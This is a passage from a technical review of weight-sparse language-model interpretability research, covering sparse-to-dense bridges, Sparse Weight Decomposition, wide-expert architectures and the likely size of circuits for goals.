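Gao and colleagues do not determine why interpretability gets worse beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Superposition may be returning. With more nonzero weights, connections are less scarce, so a model loses less by spreading a feature over several neurons. If so, features should overlap more as nonzero weights are added at constant width, and less when the model is then widened.

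One could use the single-weight test from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim to check whether superposition returns as the models grow. Gao and colleagues released the weights of all the sparse models in their experiments, so one could compare models of different sizes trained on the same data. One would need to check whether each neuron's weights have related explanations. The comparison would also have to account for effect size, because each weight may matter less in a model with more weights, which would make it harder to explain even if it had a single meaning.

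Poor optimisation could produce larger circuits too. Many neurons go dead, and Gao and colleagues think their method does not explore the possible arrangements of nonzero weights efficiently. A larger model could contain the same small circuits as a smaller one, but training may fail to find them.

To test this, one could initialise a larger model from a trained smaller one, add neurons, allow more nonzero weights, and continue training. If training preserves the small circuits and reaches the same loss as a large model trained from scratch, the larger circuits in the model trained from scratch would be a failure of optimisation. If training replaces the small circuits as the loss falls, larger circuits probably help the model predict text.

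Harder tasks are a less obvious explanation for the larger circuits, because Gao and colleagues compare models on the same 20 tasks. But a more capable model may use a more thorough method for the same task. The bracket-counting circuit, for example, fails on long lists, and one that counted correctly would probably need more nodes, even if each had one meaning. One could test this by running larger circuits on cases where smaller ones fail. If they do better, at least some of the added nodes are useful, but if they make the same mistakes, superposition or poor optimisation is more likely.

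The same tests could explain why longer training enlarges circuits. Korznikov and colleagues have released copies of models with sparse activations, saved after every 10% of training, so one could check whether individual neurons acquire more meanings as training progresses.

The existing evidence fits more than one of these explanations. Circuits get smaller as models get wider, as expected if the models are short of channels, but the dead neurons are evidence against a shortage. The on/off test doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because models tolerated it better both when they were wider and when they had more nonzero weights.

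### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues do not expect weight-sparse models to match the capability of the best dense ones, so they tried using a weight-sparse model to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model together with a set of "bridges", one before each attention block and each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a linear decoder that converts it back. The encoder is a linear map followed by AbsTopK, which keeps only the values largest in magnitude.

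Besides the ordinary pretraining loss, they penalise translation errors. If dᵢ and sᵢ are the dense and sparse residual streams before block i, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the encoder and decoder, this penalty is

Σᵢ [NMSE(fᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(gᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)]

NMSE is a squared error scaled by the size of the correct answer. A small error can still matter if it changes the one direction that the next block uses. Training therefore also uses hybrids of the two models. Some hybrids run the dense model up to block i, translate the stream, and finish in the sparse model. Others start in the sparse model and finish in the dense one. The penalty is the KL divergence between the hybrid's prediction and the original dense model's.

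Ideally, training would cover every mixture of dense and sparse blocks. A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 256 mixtures. The training uses only those that switch between the dense and sparse models once.

The researchers tested bridges on a four-layer dense model with two steering experiments. In the first, they gave the sparse and dense models code containing a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They had found a channel in the sparse model that records the type of quotation mark. They calculated how its activation would change if the mark were single, used the bridge to translate that change, and added the result to the dense model's activations. As they strengthened the change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

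The other experiment used a second bridged sparse model and a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. The prompt ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Gao and colleagues changed the channel to the value it would have after "while True". This made the dense model more likely to predict a colon, but the effect was weaker than in the quotation experiment. They interpret the result as a partial edit of the dense model's representation.

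These experiments show that researchers can use a channel in a sparse model to find a direction that affects a dense model. They do not show that the dense model's whole circuit has the same structure, and the researchers chose both channels by hand. Bridges could still help determine whether superposition is removed or only moved. Gao and colleagues suggest comparing bridged models to study superposition and interference weights. Because training pushes the two models to make the same predictions, this could control for differences in what they have learned better than comparing models that only have the same average loss.

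A sparse model bridged to a dense one has to reproduce the dense model's residual stream, so it may have to represent more features than it has channels. It could therefore need more superposition than a weight-sparse model trained alone.

### Explaining only part of a model

Gao and colleagues propose saving computation by bridging a sparse model to a frontier model only on a narrow but important range of text, such as examples of deception, refusal or goal-seeking. They think this could contribute to a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) without explaining everything the system does.

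A model for a narrow range of text needs fewer features, so it could have less superposition at the same width. But a node that has one meaning in examples of deception may have other meanings in other text. The examples would also have to include the kinds of deception that matter in practice. If they left out a rare strategy, the sparse model might have no circuit for it even if the dense model had one.

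Another way to save compute is to make a trained model sparser instead of training a sparse one from scratch. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that making attention sparser in this way leaves task circuits with up to 100 times fewer edges. These edges connect whole attention heads and MLPs, so the reduction does not show whether features overlap less inside them.

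### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Sparse Weight Decomposition (Yan et al., August 2026) rewrites a dense model's weight matrices after training. It approximates each matrix W as a product AB, where A and B together have a limited number of nonzero weights. Each column of A and the matching row of B define a new unit, which computes a weighted sum of a few input channels and writes the result to a few output channels.

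The method chooses A and B to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the activations h that the matrix receives. It alternates between improving A and improving B. One could instead minimise the difference between W and AB directly, without any text. In tests on a GPT-2 matrix, that reproduced the weights more accurately, but at high sparsity it increased the model's loss more. Matching the activations puts the limited number of weights where the model needs them most.

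For single matrices, the method needed less than 1 per cent as much data as the trained replacements Yan and colleagues compared it with. Its circuits also generally had fewer edges at the same loss. Yan and colleagues applied the method to one matrix in each of several models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B, with 27 billion parameters.

They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in the smallest GPT-2. The replacement had 26.77 million nonzero weights and a loss of 3.90. Adjusting the values of those weights, but not their positions, lowered the loss to 3.44. Their own weight-sparse model, trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights, had a loss of 3.45. The replacement used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse model used 2.88 billion. The first figure excludes GPT-2's original training, which doesn't need to be repeated when the model already exists.

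The circuit results are harder to compare with those of Gao and colleagues, because both the replacement and the sparse model are far denser than their models. So the sparse model's poor results in two of the four deletion tests do not show that superposition returns at tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Sparse Weight Decomposition also leaves most of GPT-2's representation unchanged. A new unit may read only a few residual channels, but those channels can still mix features, because nothing in GPT-2's training aligned features with individual channels. Yan and colleagues warn against assuming that each unit has one meaning. They examined six units from a circuit for comparing numbers and labelled four as related to numbers, quantities or measurements. The other two seemed to respond to syntax or names. The factorisation is not unique, so a different text sample or starting point could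 produce different units.

The method greatly reduces the compute needed to get sparse connections in a large model, but it is uncertain how well it works when applied to the whole model. The loss of 3.90 before fine-tuning suggests that errors accumulate across matrices, and Yan and colleagues have replaced every matrix in only one model, GPT-2 Small.

### Combining sparse connections with experts

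Gao and colleagues are also interested in weight-sparse mixtures of experts. A GPU can easily skip a whole inactive expert, so a model could be wider without using its full width on every token. Inside each expert, sparse weights would limit how many features a neuron could mix. The router would need to be constrained too, because a dense router would be another place where superposition could occur.

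It is unclear whether anyone has trained such a model. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent design. Each layer has 768 experts, one for each channel of the residual stream. Every expert can read all the channels but can write only to its own. The router selects 38 experts per token. Each expert has eight hidden values. If all the experts in a layer were written as a single MLP, only 1 in 768 weights in its output matrix would be nonzero. The input weights are dense and make up more than 99.9 per cent of the experts' weights.

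Mankash and colleagues trained this design alongside a dense model and an ordinary mixture of experts, each with 19 layers, on 10 billion tokens. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each output channel from passages where the layer wrote an especially large value to it. Their score, coordinate specificity, is higher when a channel's description fits new passages for that channel better than a description borrowed from another channel does.

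| Model | Parameters | Loss | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 103.5 million | 2.452 | 0.375 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 363.7 million | 2.22 | 0.268 |
| One output channel per expert | 274.2 million | 2.417 | 0.523 |

All three models use similar amounts of computation per token. The new design is easier to interpret than the dense model and has a slightly lower loss, although it also has more parameters. Its loss is about 0.2 higher than the ordinary mixture's, so restricting the outputs raises the loss.

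Much of the new design's lead in specificity may come from aligning features with output channels rather than from reducing superposition. Giving each expert its own channel creates a privileged basis in the layer's output, while the other two models do little to align features with individual channels. An SAE can find features that are not aligned with channels. When Mankash and colleagues trained one on the dense model's outputs, specificity rose to 0.489, close to the new design's score without an SAE. An SAE also raised the new design's score, to 0.556, which suggests that some of its channels still mix features or split them up.

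The guarantee that experts write to separate channels also holds only within one layer. Each residual channel receives contributions from one expert in each of the 19 layers, and these experts could have unrelated meanings. Mankash and colleagues acknowledge that attention and later layers may combine channels again. Their example about angles also shows some spreading across channels. To make the model continue "A rectangle has four" with "degrees" instead of "sides", they added values from seven channels that were active on "A right angle is 90".

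The design has not been tested at the scale of current mixture-of-experts models, but ordinary models of this kind provide some evidence about the effect of growth. Herbst and colleagues found that their labels for experts were more reliable in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the sparsest of the three models they labelled, average scores often exceeded 0.9. This is compatible with results from toy models, where those with more experts had less overlap inside each expert. But the three labelled models differ in many other ways, the labels reflect only each expert's strongest activations, and topics still far outnumber experts.

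### How large would a circuit for goals be?

Even a model without superposition might be too complicated to understand. When Gao and colleagues announced their work on the AI Alignment Forum, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it could scale to larger circuits. The core of the circuit that closes strings has two neurons and two attention channels, and he expected a model's high-level goals and the principles it uses for important decisions to involve far more.

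Gao and colleagues share much of this concern. They expect their method to produce extremely large circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models, even under optimistic assumptions, because it explains behaviour in terms of single neurons and channels. Their long-term aim is a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They think people may need automated tools to understand its circuits, and hope that sparse circuits would give those tools simpler parts to work with. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

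A goal could depend on thousands of features, each with its own node, so a large circuit for goals would not by itself be evidence of superposition. To test for superposition, researchers would have to check what each node does outside the decisions they were studying.

Finding the circuit would also be difficult. Pruning needs a task with known right answers, such as which quotation mark closes a string. A goal may affect many kinds of decisions, and two different goals can lead to the same choice in every example a researcher has collected. Drori's pronoun experiment, in which pruning often found the wrong rule, had this problem on a small scale.
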